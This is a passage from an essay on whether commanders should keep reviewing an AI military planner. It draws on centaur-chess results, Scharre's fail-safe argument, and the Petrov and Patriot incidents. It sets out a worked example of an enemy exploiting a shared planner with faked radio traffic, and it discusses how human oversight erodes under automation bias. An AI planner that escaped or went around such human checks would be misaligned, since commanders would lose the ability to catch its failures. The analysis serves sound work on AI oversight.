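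The question was still open in January 2025, when the PLA's official newspaper printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) of China's National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, had led the design of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. He and Rong write that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with humans, would react far faster than any person. They argue that withholding the authority to fire from such a system would greatly weaken its power to deter, but they doubt that anyone can entrust it with decisions about life and death. They conclude that AI must stay under human control, and so reject the hyperwar argument's conclusion even though they accept nearly all its premises.

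### Why rivals might drop the human early

Competition can push people out of decisions even when they still improve those decisions. Suppose again that a brigade is defending a river, and that its officers need thirty minutes to review the planner's proposals and usually make them better. If the attacker's officers do the same, the delay does little harm. If the attacker's planner issues new orders every ten minutes without review, the attacking units will have three sets of orders by the time the brigade sends its first. The brigade's improved plan may then fit a situation that no longer exists. Its commander could reasonably send out the unreviewed plan instead, even though the officers would have found faults in it.

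Both armies might prefer a war in which both keep the review, but neither can tell whether the other has kept it, and an army that keeps it alone is at a disadvantage because it acts more slowly. Husain applied this reasoning to the United States when he told Fifth Domain that too much human control would leave the country at the mercy of faster enemies. Kania thought the PLA might be less averse than the US military to taking humans out of the loop for an advantage, which is a reason to expect such an enemy. American officers who read Kania's report and Chinese officers who read Husain's remarks therefore both have grounds to hurry.

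This pressure differs from the one in centaur chess, where the human drops out because the engine plays better alone. An army may remove its officers because it fears the enemy has done so, before anyone knows whether the AI planner is good enough. Rong and Hu expect technology gaps between countries to bring immature AGI weapons onto the battlefield for much the same reason. They add that when attack is easier than defence, the best way to defend is to strike first, which leaves even less time for review. If humans disappeared from military decisions, that would therefore be weak evidence that they had stopped being useful.

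In the same interview, Husain also warned that cutting human control too far and too soon would compromise transparency and safety, and he named finding the right balance as one of the few things likely to decide a hyperwar. A treaty could in principle relieve the pressure, and Sparrow and Henschke ask whether a ban on putting soldiers under machine command would be desirable or even feasible. Inspectors would find such a ban hard to enforce, because an army could keep an officer at every desk and order them all to approve whatever the AI planner proposed.

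## The case for keeping commanders as a check on an AI planner

A commander adds nothing to an AI planner's plans by approving all of them, but might be worth keeping to stop the rare plan that would lose a brigade, even if the reviews usually cause small delays and make the plans slightly worse. This argument doesn't require human–machine teams to be stronger than machines alone, although the American officials who brought centaur chess into defence policy claimed that they were.

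### Robert Work and the Third Offset

In 2014 the US Defense Department began looking for technologies that would offset recent Chinese and Russian military advances. A 2021 history by the research organisation RAND gives most of the credit for the effort to Robert Work, the deputy secretary. Officials called it the Third Offset because it followed two earlier ones, based on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided weapons in the 1970s. In a speech reported in DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work said the core of the effort was a hypothesis that AI and autonomous systems would bring a new era of "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming".

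Work's evidence came partly from chess. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) quotes him telling a defence forum in California that Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov mattered less than the 2005 freestyle tournament, which two amateurs with three PCs won against "a field of supercomputers and grandmasters". That description of the field is fair, but the amateurs beat other human–machine teams in the knock-out rounds. According to *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*, an article reposted on an internet forum, Work also cited Tyler Cowen's book as showing that a person and a machine together always beat a machine, although Cowen had made an exception for people with too little skill.

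The idea spread beyond Work's office. In 2015 the head of intelligence at the Army's training command told Breaking Defense that a conference had discussed centaur chess as a model for helicopter pilots who must also direct drones. In a paper for a NATO research meeting, Black and Darken (2024), of the Naval Postgraduate School, repeated the claim that human intuition and machine calculation together had produced better chess than either could alone. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applies the centaur model to the staffs who plan whole campaigns.

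In his California speech, Work made two separate claims. The first was that a machine helps people "make better decisions faster", so a human–machine team outfights a machine alone. The second was that automated systems can fail because their algorithms are based on old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing strategy. On this account, the human is there to handle situations the machine's makers did not foresee.

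The disappearance of the centaur's advantage in chess is direct evidence against the claim that human–AI teams are stronger than AI alone. Chess results are poor evidence about whether a human check prevents disastrous failures, because every lost game counts the same, however badly the loser played, whereas some defeats in war do far more harm than others.

### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

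Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, developed the claim about failure in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. One chapter, "Centaur Warfighting", shares its title with a law journal article he published that year. The report is about weapons that choose their own targets, so applying it to AI planners requires a further inference.

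Scharre distinguishes three roles that people play in an attack. The essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target. The moral agent judges whether force is justified in the particular case, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the civilian deaths it may cause. The fail-safe steps in when the weapon goes wrong or circumstances change.

An incident in the Kosovo war shows one person acting as operator, moral agent and fail-safe. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at a Serbian radar, using coordinates from headquarters, and steered it using the infrared picture from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed the outline of a church and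 nothing identifiable as a radar. A satellite-guided bomb would not have needed steering, but a crew that could see the target and call off the bomb would still have been moral agent and fail-safe.

If an AI planner becomes better than a brigade's staff at deciding where to send the reserve, the staff is no longer an essential operator, much as airline pilots are not for most of a flight. The staff is still a moral agent, because being good at holding a river is not enough to decide whether the brigade should shell a crossing that refugees are using. Commanders could write such limits into the planner's instructions in advance, but they would still be the ones deciding, and they could not anticipate every case that arises in war.

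The planner's average performance doesn't settle whether the staff is still a useful fail-safe. Officers can stop a bad plan only if they can recognise it in time. Scharre's best example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov was no better than the system at reading satellite data, but he knew something about first strikes that the system did not take into account. An officer who asks why nobody has seen bridging equipment in the north is likewise checking for something the planner may have left out.

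Scharre's report also cites chess, stating that the best players in the world are human–machine teams. But Scharre acknowledges in a footnote that a human adds nothing when there are only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, and expects that limit to lengthen as computers improve, until humans add nothing at any speed. The teams' advantage in strength was therefore temporary by Scharre's own reasoning. The argument that commanders can catch a planner's failures still holds after that advantage ends, so long as planners have failures that people can recognise.

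### Average losses and worst losses

Every copy of a program has the same faults. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider what would happen if all their autonomous weapons of one type failed together, and warns that enemies will look for predictable behaviour to exploit. People make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one.

The same reasoning applies to planners, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten brigades defend a river, all using the same planner. In an ordinary attack, a brigade that follows the planner without review has a 5% chance of defeat. A brigade whose officers review the plans has a 10% chance, because reviews take time and officers sometimes overrule a sound plan. Then the enemy discovers that heavy radio traffic misleads the planner, and fakes such traffic along the whole river at once. Brigades that follow the planner without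 review now have a 90% chance of defeat. Officers who review the plans detect the trick 75% of the time. Their brigade's chance of defeat is 10% if they detect it and 90% if they don't, so on average three of the ten brigades are defeated with review, compared with nine without it.

| Situation | Full deference: brigades lost | Hybrid command: brigades lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 0.5 | 1 |
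| Attack using the exploit | 9 | 3 |
| Average, if 1 attack in 20 uses the exploit | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Average, if 1 attack in 5 uses the exploit | 2.2 | 1.4 |

If *p* is the share of attacks that use the exploit, full deference loses 0.5 + 8.5*p* brigades on average and hybrid command loses 1 + 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/13, or about 8%. Below that, a commander who cares only about average losses should abolish the reviews. A commander who must avoid losing nine brigades in a day should keep them even then, and accept somewhat heavier losses on ordinary days.

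Nobody knows *p*, which makes the choice harder. Organisations estimate rare disasters badly even without an enemy. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a flight ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. In war, *p* is even harder to estimate because it depends on what the enemy does. An opponent who has found an exploit will save it for an important battle and then use it wherever it works. Peacetime tests and early skirmishes could therefore make full deference look safer than it is.

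The example also assumes that the ten staffs succeed or fail independently. If the front collapses when six or more brigades fall, the exploit causes a collapse about one time in 20 under hybrid command with independent staffs. If the staffs instead all see through the trick or all miss it, average losses are still three brigades, but the chance of collapse rises to one in four. Black and Darken give a reason to worry about this. In arguing for letting AI suggest unfamiliar plans, they write that most senior planners have had the same training, schooling and careers, and so probably think alike. Much of the protection in Scharre's argument comes from differences between people, which armies work hard to reduce.

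Using different AI planners could also provide some variety. If five brigades used one planner and five used another, a trick that fooled one planner might fail against the other, even without human review. That would weaken the case for human review, although planners from different companies might share faults if they were trained on similar data and simulations. Officers are useful as a fail-safe because they judge very differently from the planner, and that advantage shrinks if they learned the job by working with it.

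### Can the check be kept alive?

A person who almost never has to intervene may do it badly when the time comes. On 1 June 2009 the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 froze over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots identified the problem within eleven seconds, but they then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames confusing displays and automation that the pilots did not understand, so the crash can't be attributed simply to lost skill, but it does show that having the power to take over doesn't make a person a working fail-safe.

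Officers also learn to stop objecting when exploits are rare. In the example, suppose officers suspect an exploit in one ordinary attack in ten. If real exploits occur in one attack in 20, then 1,000 attacks produce about 38 justified alarms and 95 false ones. An officer whose alarms are wrong seven times in ten will reasonably grow reluctant to speak up, and to an observer that reluctance looks the same as automation bias. An army could counteract it by planting exploits in exercises, so that officers see them more often than the enemy would use them.

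Frequent intervention can make decisions too slow. At least 30 countries have missile and rocket defences that can fire without waiting for approval, because a mass attack would overwhelm people who had to authorise every shot. Scharre argues that in many other uses, people can authorise only the targets and leave the rest to the machine with little delay. Commanders usually have more time to review a plan for using a reserve than to respond to an incoming rocket, but the review may still take too long against an enemy that no longer reviews its own plans. Scharre acknowledged in an interview with 80,000 Hours that war might become too fast for humans over several decades. Commanders could save time by reviewing only the decisions they can't reverse, such as committing the last reserve, but an enemy who learned which decisions went unreviewed would then try to exploit those.

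The most damaging objection is that the person approving a machine's decision may not check it. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile. The battery needed a person's approval to fire. The operator accepted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Commanders then put the Patriots on standby, but nine days after the first shooting another battery destroyed an American F/A-18. The battery's crew had made the system ready in response to a false missile track, apparently without realising that it was in a mode that would fire automatically.

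Scharre nevertheless counts the Patriots as evidence for the fail-safe, since people regained control each time and prevented a string of further losses. That is less protection than most people imagine when they hear that there is a human in the loop. Officers overseeing an AI planner may well lose the first brigade to an exploit and save those the enemy has not yet attacked. This helps if the attacks come one after another, but not if they come at the same time, as in the example, and a competent enemy would prefer to attack that way.

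For a commander's approval to count, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, require informed and conscious decisions, enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Planners make that information hard to supply because, as the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* points out, AI systems filter what commanders see and shape their options. If a planner offers three ways of defending the north, choosing among them will not reveal that the attack is coming in the south. A 2018 study by CNA, a research organisation that analyses military operations, concluded from recent battlefields that controls focused on the final decision to fire do not protect civilians adequately. To catch a planner's mistakes,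 officers need some reports that have not passed through the planner, and a say before it has narrowed the options.

### What current policy asks of commanders

American policy provides for human control in general terms but sets specific requirements for speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy for "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy includes the principle that "speed wins" and an order to report monthly on how fast the flagship projects deploy systems and complete their operational cycles. A staff that took thirty minutes to review a plan would lengthen the reported operational cycle, and the speed figures would not reflect the benefit if that review prevented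 the loss of a brigade.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to Scharre's fail-safe, but the memorandum does not require anyone to approve plans that AI produces. Its passage on commanders' accountability concerns civil liberties, surveillance and ideological bias, not the quality of military judgement. It also directs agencies to buy models from several vendors to avoid depending on one supplier. If units ended up with different planners as a result, fewer of them would share the same weakness.

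In China, Rong and Hu's call for human control is a signal of respectable opinion within the army, not a regulation.

The most detailed American rules are in Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated in January 2023. DoD ManTech describes the directive's purpose as leaving commanders and operators of such weapons "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders have trouble learning what counts as appropriate. The June memorandum gave the department 90 days to revise the directive, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

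The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* comes close to addressing exploits. It requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if modifications to it make the expected enemy countermeasures substantially different from those covered by the original approval. This at least brings the enemy's adaptation to the attention of senior officials. But the rule covers only countermeasures that somebody expects, and an exploit against an AI planner does its damage before anyone expects it.

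Proposals for stricter rules also concentrate on weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, asks Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in decisions to kill. It argues that autonomy is most useful when decisions must be fast or communications are down, which is also when AI models are most fragile and operators most prone to automation bias. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. A planner that only tells a brigade where to send its reserve selects no targets, so it would fall outside even that wider definition.

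## When human help stopped winning games in chess

When Robert Work told his California audience about the two amateurs and their three PCs in 2015, the tournament was already ten years old. In later freestyle events, the advantage of human help shrank. Human–machine teams won nearly every final in 2006 and 2007, led unaided engines narrowly in 2014 and did no better than them in 2017. The decline is hard to date exactly, because organisers designed the tournaments to find a champion rather than to compare centaurs with engines, and because more and more games ended in draws.

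### Engines in the qualifiers, centaurs in the finals

The PAL group, sponsor of the 2005 tournament, had paid for seven more by the spring of 2008. In most of them, an open tournament of eight or nine rounds selected eight or ten finalists, who then all played one another.

Engines playing without human help did very well in the open stage. In *Freestyle tournament* (2006), Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in the series, described the first upset. Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in the chess world, registered shortly before the start, let the engine Rybka play for him on a single Pentium computer and scored 7½ out of 8. Nearly 100 of the 146 entrants were centaurs and only 24 let an engine play throughout, yet engines took four of the eight places in the final. Two of the roughly thirty titled players qualified. Each side had 45 minutes per game plus five seconds per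 move, and Nickel wondered whether such fast games favoured engines.

The organisers then went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds, but engines kept winning the open stage. In the autumn of 2006 a Greek enthusiast's engine, entered as Nebula, won it with 6½ out of 8, according to Nickel's *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2006). In June 2007 Rybka, running on 32 processors and entered as Mission Control, did the same. By then about half of the 112 entrants were letting their engines play automatically, including five of the ten qualifiers, according to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

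Engines did worse in the finals. Nebula shared third place in 2006. Mission Control came sixth in 2007 with four points from nine games, two points behind the winning team of Rybka's programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both international masters. Nickel thought engines struggled in finals because their opponents came prepared. Finalists had weeks to study one another's games, while entrants in the open stage learned whom they would play only shortly before the game. When Nickel faced Mission Control in the open stage, he could not tell whether he was playing an engine or a centaur. In the first round of the 2007 final, an opponent led Mission Control into a fashionable opening, departed from the engine's stored moves on move 21 and won five moves later.

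Much of the human contribution therefore came before the game started. This makes it harder to compare centaurs with unaided engines, because the person who runs an unaided engine also chooses its openings and hardware. Mission Control's operator credited his success in the open stage partly to better opening preparation.

The full table of the 2007 final, in Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007), allows a rough estimate of the centaurs' advantage. Four finalists had qualified as engines and apparently still played as engines in the final. Against them, the four clearest centaurs won five games, lost one and drew ten, a score of 62.5%, or a lead of almost 90 Elo points. Sixteen games are far too few to rely on, and the result is only 1.8 standard errors from an even score, while statisticians usually want at least two before they treat a difference as more than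 luck.

The two finalists missing from that sum show how loosely the labels were applied. Klosterfrau, whom Nickel counted as a centaur, consulted a human in only two games and tied with the other runners-up. Flyingfatman, another runner-up, played six rounds of the event with an engine alone.

Luck also helped the centaurs in the fourth event. The Czech team Xakru won its final in October 2006 with six points from nine. Its two members, an international master and a strong amateur, lived 250 kilometres apart, talked over Skype and used up to four computers. They said they knew the engines' weaknesses and tried to keep the positions confusing. But Nebula lost its last game and would have caught them with a win, and the only undefeated finalist, Jazzled, let Rybka play on its own. In *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (2006), Nickel called the result a "clear, but lucky dominance"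 of centaurs and a very good message for freestyle chess. He was promoting the events, which makes his admission of luck somewhat more credible.

Engines playing alone also took three of the first five places in Nickel's rating list after the sixth event, which was based on 2,445 games. Varkey's was first, Mission Control fourth and Nebula fifth. Their ratings are less certain because none of them had played more than 24 games, while the second-placed Rajlich team had played 62. Even so, the best unaided engines were already close to the best centaurs in 2007, ten years before the centaurs' advantage disappeared.

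### Was the 2006 champion a machine?

Centaurs may not have won all of these tournaments. Zorchamp, the winner of the second event in April 2006, came from Abu Dhabi and used Hydra, the sponsor's chess computer, which by then had 64 processors. If nobody intervened in Hydra's play, a machine alone won one of the first seven titles.

The evidence from before the final suggests that Zorchamp, the Hydra entry, was a machine playing alone. Hydra's developers had said in 2005 that that year's Zorchamp entry played without any human involvement. In his preview of the 2006 final, Nickel listed Hydra with the "other engine players", separately from the centaurs. His count of the finalists confirms this classification. He wrote that four pure engines had reached the final, but he named four centaurs and only three other engines, so his count is correct only if Zorchamp was the fourth engine.

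Later evidence points the other way. By October 2006 Nickel was passing on rumours that the Abu Dhabi patron used Hydra "in centaur style", together with other engines, though he added that nobody had any details because the player was secretive. In June 2007 he wrote that spectators would watch to see whether an engine-only player would become champion for the first time, which implies that he no longer counted Zorchamp as an engine-only player.

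The operator may have changed his method between events, as entrants often did. In the second event alone, 25 players switched between centaur and engine play. The best evidence for April 2006 is the preview, which Nickel wrote a few days before the games and before the rumours appeared in his reports. It makes a machine the more likely winner, but this is far from certain. Human–machine teams won the other six of the first seven events, so centaurs had a strong record even if a machine won in April 2006.

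### Judging the moves instead of the results

Titles are a poor measure of how well centaurs played, because one lucky game can decide a title. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, judged the quality of the centaurs' moves directly. In 2010 he analysed the freestyle games with Rybka 3. Tyler Cowen saw similar results while writing *Average Is Over*. But many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so an analysis by Rybka could favour them. In 2013 Regan repeated the analysis with the newly released Stockfish 4. Only its ancestor, Glaurung, had existed when the tournaments took place. He published the results as *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

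Each data point in the study is one entrant's performance in one event or one ten-game stretch of a match, with at least 100 moves to analyse. Regan had 850 such performances from the eight freestyle tournaments. For comparison he took 425 performances from international computer tournaments of the same years and 424 from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines. Stockfish searched each position to a depth of 19 half-moves, and Regan then calculated three measures:

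- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice
- the average error per move, meaning how much worse Stockfish rated the move played than its own choice
- the same average error, adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player was, because players make larger errors in lopsided positions

The comparison included about as many freestyle performances as computer ones, so each group should have taken about half of the top places if they played equally well. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places for matching moves, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They took just under half of the top places on the two error measures. Regan attributed this to the CEGT matches, whose engines made smaller errors than engines in the other computer tournaments.

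One plausible reason is that the CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while most freestyle players had one hour for the whole game plus 15 seconds a move. Many of the freestyle teams were also weak or badly equipped. Freestyle teams could still have a high share of the top places if their performances varied more than those of engines, because a list of the best hundred does not measure average performance.

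The measures can also give different results because a team that usually finds the best move but occasionally makes a large mistake will do well on matching and badly on error. People who enter moves by hand under time pressure are likely to play this way. On this reading, the best centaurs of 2005 to 2008 did choose better moves than the engines of their day, but also made human mistakes that worsened their error scores.

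Regan acknowledged a further bias, against the centaurs. He added computer tournaments from the five years after the series ended, which meant comparing freestyle teams with newer engines, one of them closely related to the engine he used as judge. The freestyle teams still led on matching moves, but the two groups came closer to parity on the error measures. His analysis is the best evidence that centaurs of the 2000s owed their success to more than luck, but it doesn't show whether the same people could improve the engines that came later.

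### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The next large comparison came six years after the last PAL tournament. In February 2014, thirty invited players began a 29-round round-robin on the InfinityChess server, with a $20,000 prize fund. They had 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move, longer than in most of the earlier events. Before each round they could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine usually did, three occasionally did, and two always used an engine alone.

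Nickel, now the tournament director, compared the two ways of playing after 18 rounds in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. In 96 games between centaurs and engines, the centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. That gave them 53½ points to 42½, or 0.557 points per game, and the Elo formula turns this into

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 40 points.

Chance alone could produce such a lead. Given this mix of wins, draws and losses, the average score over 96 games has a standard error of about 0.031 points per game. The centaurs scored 0.057 points per game above even, or 1.8 standard errors. The games are consistent with a true advantage of anywhere from roughly zero to 80 Elo points.

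The centaurs had also played White more often, which is an advantage at any level.

| Centaurs playing | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both colours | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

Giving the two colours equal weight reduces the centaurs' lead to about 30 Elo points, or 1.5 standard errors. Nickel concluded from their 20 wins with White that centaurs were good at exploiting an opening advantage but added almost nothing without one. The centaurs scored 65% with White, nine percentage points more than the engines' 56%.

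The centaurs' lead came entirely from games against engines on ordinary hardware. Cryptic, a private engine from Abu Dhabi running on much stronger hardware, played 30 of the 96 games and scored 50%, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. The centaurs scored 58% against all the other engines. Human players in 2014 may therefore have helped about as much as better hardware, though with so few games the difference between 50% and 58% could be luck.

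Nickel's list of what helped and hurt centaurs explains how their advantage could be so small. A centaur could compare several engines, choose among moves they rated equally and exploit a particular engine's known weaknesses. But operating the software took time. An engine plays its stored opening moves instantly and gains 15 seconds for each, so it has extra time when it starts calculating, and it keeps calculating throughout its opponent's turn. Nickel added that engines on ordinary four-core computers now played many endings without error that they used to misplay. Fixing an engine's mistakes in such endings had been one of the centaur's best sources of points.

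People also made mistakes that no engine would. Juan Molina (2014), a Spanish entrant, examined the decisive games afterwards in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*. He found that accidents had clearly changed five results, including one in which a slip of the mouse put a queen on the wrong square, and that accidents or needless resignations had at least affected the outcome of ten more games. Some of these were engine bugs, but most were human errors. After he removed them, the gap between the top two players and the third shrank to 20 to 30 Elo points, about the size of the centaurs' whole advantage over engines.

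Anson Williams, who had captained the winning team in the seventh PAL event, won again with three partners under the name Intagrand. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that they scored 20½ points from 29 games, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala, a Filipino engineer who competed without teammates. Alcala had beaten one of the unaided engines by following the plan from an earlier game that it had lost. After presenting Alcala's game, Bobby Ang's newspaper column *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014) claims that man and machine would still beat a machine any time, though this might change. Because five-sixths of the field were centaurs, it is not very surprising that two of them finished at the top, and the final table doesn't separate centaur games from engine games. Nickel's 96 games therefore remain the best direct comparison.

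In August of the same year the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the strongest players in the world, lost a four-game match to Stockfish 3–1. He had the help of Rybka, by then an outdated engine, in two games and started the other two with a pawn more than Stockfish. Nine years earlier, grandmasters with ordinary laptops had outplayed Hydra, but Nakamura, a better player than they were, could not make up for the gap between Rybka and Stockfish. The match did not test whether Nakamura and Stockfish together would have played better than Stockfish alone.

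### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

In the spring of 2017 InfinityChess held a larger tournament, again with $20,000 in prizes, and about eighty people took part. When sixty had signed up, a notice on the forum described about a third of them as freestyle players. A participant who posted as Ozymandias, the name under which Molina had played in 2014, calculated a performance rating for each entrant from the opponents they had met. He rated each person's centaur and engine games separately. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Ozymandias, 2017) lists the following top places after 20 rounds, leaving out people with only one game in the mode listed.

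| Entrant | Mode | Score | Performance rating | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Engine | 11½ of 20 | 2600 | 85% |
| Soloman | Engine | 11½ of 20 | 2594 | 85% |
| Thomas_A_Anderson | Centaur | 11 of 20 | 2589 | 90% |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Centaur | 11 of 20 | 2588 | 90% |
| Regina_H.Milch | Centaur | 10½ of 19 | 2587 | 89% |

These standings are unofficial. Ozymandias changed some results that he thought mouse slips or lost connections had distorted, and he found eight cases where the server's files recorded a game under the wrong mode. No such correction would change the main finding that the best engine finished half a point ahead of the best centaur over 20 games, with neither losing any. Ozymandias pointed out that Zor was lucky to meet two opponents rated more than 200 points below it, one of whom repeated, up to move 26, a losing line that another player had already tried against it.

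About 89% of the games ended in draws, so the ranking depended on who won two or three games against the weaker players. Most of the field were engine players, but among entrants with at least 18 games in one mode, five of the top ten and all of the bottom three were centaurs. An experienced person seems to have done no harm and may have helped slightly, while an inexperienced one could lose a third of the games despite having access to the same software as everyone else.

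The participants discussed the outcome on the same forum in *$20,000 ICUC*. Ozymandias still thought a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that choosing to play as a centaur had become a matter of style. Jef Kaan, a correspondence player who had taken part as a centaur, disagreed. He said he could choose better opening moves than the automatic book, and that Stockfish still had positional flaws, so at critical moments he checked other engines and picked an aggressive move when his intuition agreed. Ozymandias replied that one of Kaan's two wins was nearly a gift, because the opponent's stored opening had led it into a bad position.

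Thomas Zipproth, who maintained a large opening book for engines, had noticed the change about eighteen months earlier. Until then, he wrote, there had always been some openings that engines could not handle, but now he could fix every such opening by calculating the critical lines and adding them to the book. The exceptions were very closed positions, some misjudged endings, and fortresses, where the side with less material has a defence that cannot be broken, but these were too rare to matter. Most wins in the 2017 event came from errors in the opening book or from weak opponents. By his account, the centaur's advantage ended in about 2015 or 2016, a year or two before AlphaZero and four before Stockfish adopted a neural network.

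InfinityChess has since suspended its server, and no freestyle event of comparable size has replaced its tournaments. The best evidence for the years after 2017 comes from correspondence chess.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, which gives them the best chance of finding something that an engine misses. Regan wrote in 2013 that the federation's championships did not forbid computer use, though even finalists felt there were grey areas. The current rule removes that doubt by requiring rated events to allow computers.

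The extra time has not produced more wins. In the final of the 32nd world correspondence championship, which the American Jon Edwards won in 2022, 119 of the 136 games were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17.

The other finalists were closely matched. A final of 136 games means 17 players met once each, so 120 of the games did not involve the player who lost 13 times. At least 116 of those 120 games, or about 97%, were draws. Thirteen of the other sixteen finalists beat that player, so the win gave them no advantage over most of the field. The order at the top depended on a few other games and the tie-break rules.

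The 32nd final gives little support to the idea that more time for human thought restores the human's value. Freestyle players in 2007 had expected slower games to help centaurs, and nearly three-fifths of those who answered a poll after the sixth event wanted a tournament with two hours per game. But more time also helps the engine, which at several days per move may play well enough that the person has nothing to correct. Edwards may still have won through skill. Better judgement about which openings would stay difficult for longest could gain a player half a point a year, but a final with so few decisive games would seldom show it.

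### Two explanations for the draws

The results up to 2017 could mean that people no longer improve on an engine's moves, or that they still do but the draws hide it.

The share of draws certainly rose.

| Event | Kind of event | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Second PAL event, March 2006 | Open stage | 37% |
| Third PAL event, July 2006 | Final | 75% |
| Fourth PAL event, October 2006 | Final | 60% |
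| Sixth PAL event, June 2007 | Final | 62% |
| Eighth PAL event, April 2008 | Open stage | 55% |
| Freestyle Battle, first 18 rounds, 2014 | Everyone plays everyone | 67% |
| Ultimate Challenge, 2017 | Open | 89% |
| 32nd correspondence final | Everyone plays everyone | 88% |

Finals always had more draws than open stages because the players were closer in strength, so the fairest comparison is between the open events. In those, the share of draws rose from 37% in 2006 to 55% in 2008 and 89% in 2017. In its report on the eighth event, ChessBase noted that games of 30 moves or fewer, most of them draws, had doubled from 10% to 20% of all games, and suggested that stronger hardware and software might be why. Engines without human partners draw nearly as often when evenly matched. Chessdom reported that in the final of the fourteenth season of TCEC, the main engine championship, Stockfish beat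 the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero by 50½–49½, with 81 draws in 100 games.

With 89% of games drawn, even a centaur that never lost to an engine and won every decisive game would score only 0.555 per game (0.445 from draws and 0.11 from wins), a lead of 38 Elo points. The centaurs of 2014 needed to win only 65% of their decisive games for about the same lead, because far more of their games were decisive. If they had kept winning 65% of decisive games in 2017, their lead would have been about 11 points. They would have needed about 400 games against engines for that lead to be two standard errors above zero, but no entrant played more than about 20.

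The 2017 results therefore cannot rule out a small human contribution. But engines draw because they make few mistakes that an opponent can punish, which leaves a human partner few chances to earn points by preventing or punishing mistakes. If Zipproth was right that nearly every opening had become defensible, human partners had lost their two main sources of wins from 2006 and 2007, which were surprises in the opening and endings that engines misjudged. A person may still choose a slightly better move than the engine, but this does not affect the result if both moves lead to a draw.

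Both explanations can be true, and which one matters depends on whether the goal is to win tournaments or to learn whether human judgement can still improve a strong machine's choices. A contribution that never changes a result is worth nothing to a tournament player, but the draws don't prove that human judgement can't improve the machine's choices.

### A test that could separate them

Zipproth proposed reducing draws by making everyone start from fixed, risky openings, such as the King's Gambit in two rounds and the Benko Gambit in the next two. In both, one side gives up a pawn early for active play. Neither opening loses by force, and players know less about them than about the main openings, so more games should have a winner.

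Ozymandias objected that an opening that is hard to defend is a much bigger handicap against a strong opponent than against a weak one, so the pairings could decide the tournament. He added that members of the organising team were also playing, so the team would have to announce the openings well in advance to avoid suspicion. He preferred to ban the Marshall Attack, a defence he thought had made White's most popular opening pointless, and to ban other openings as they became exhausted.

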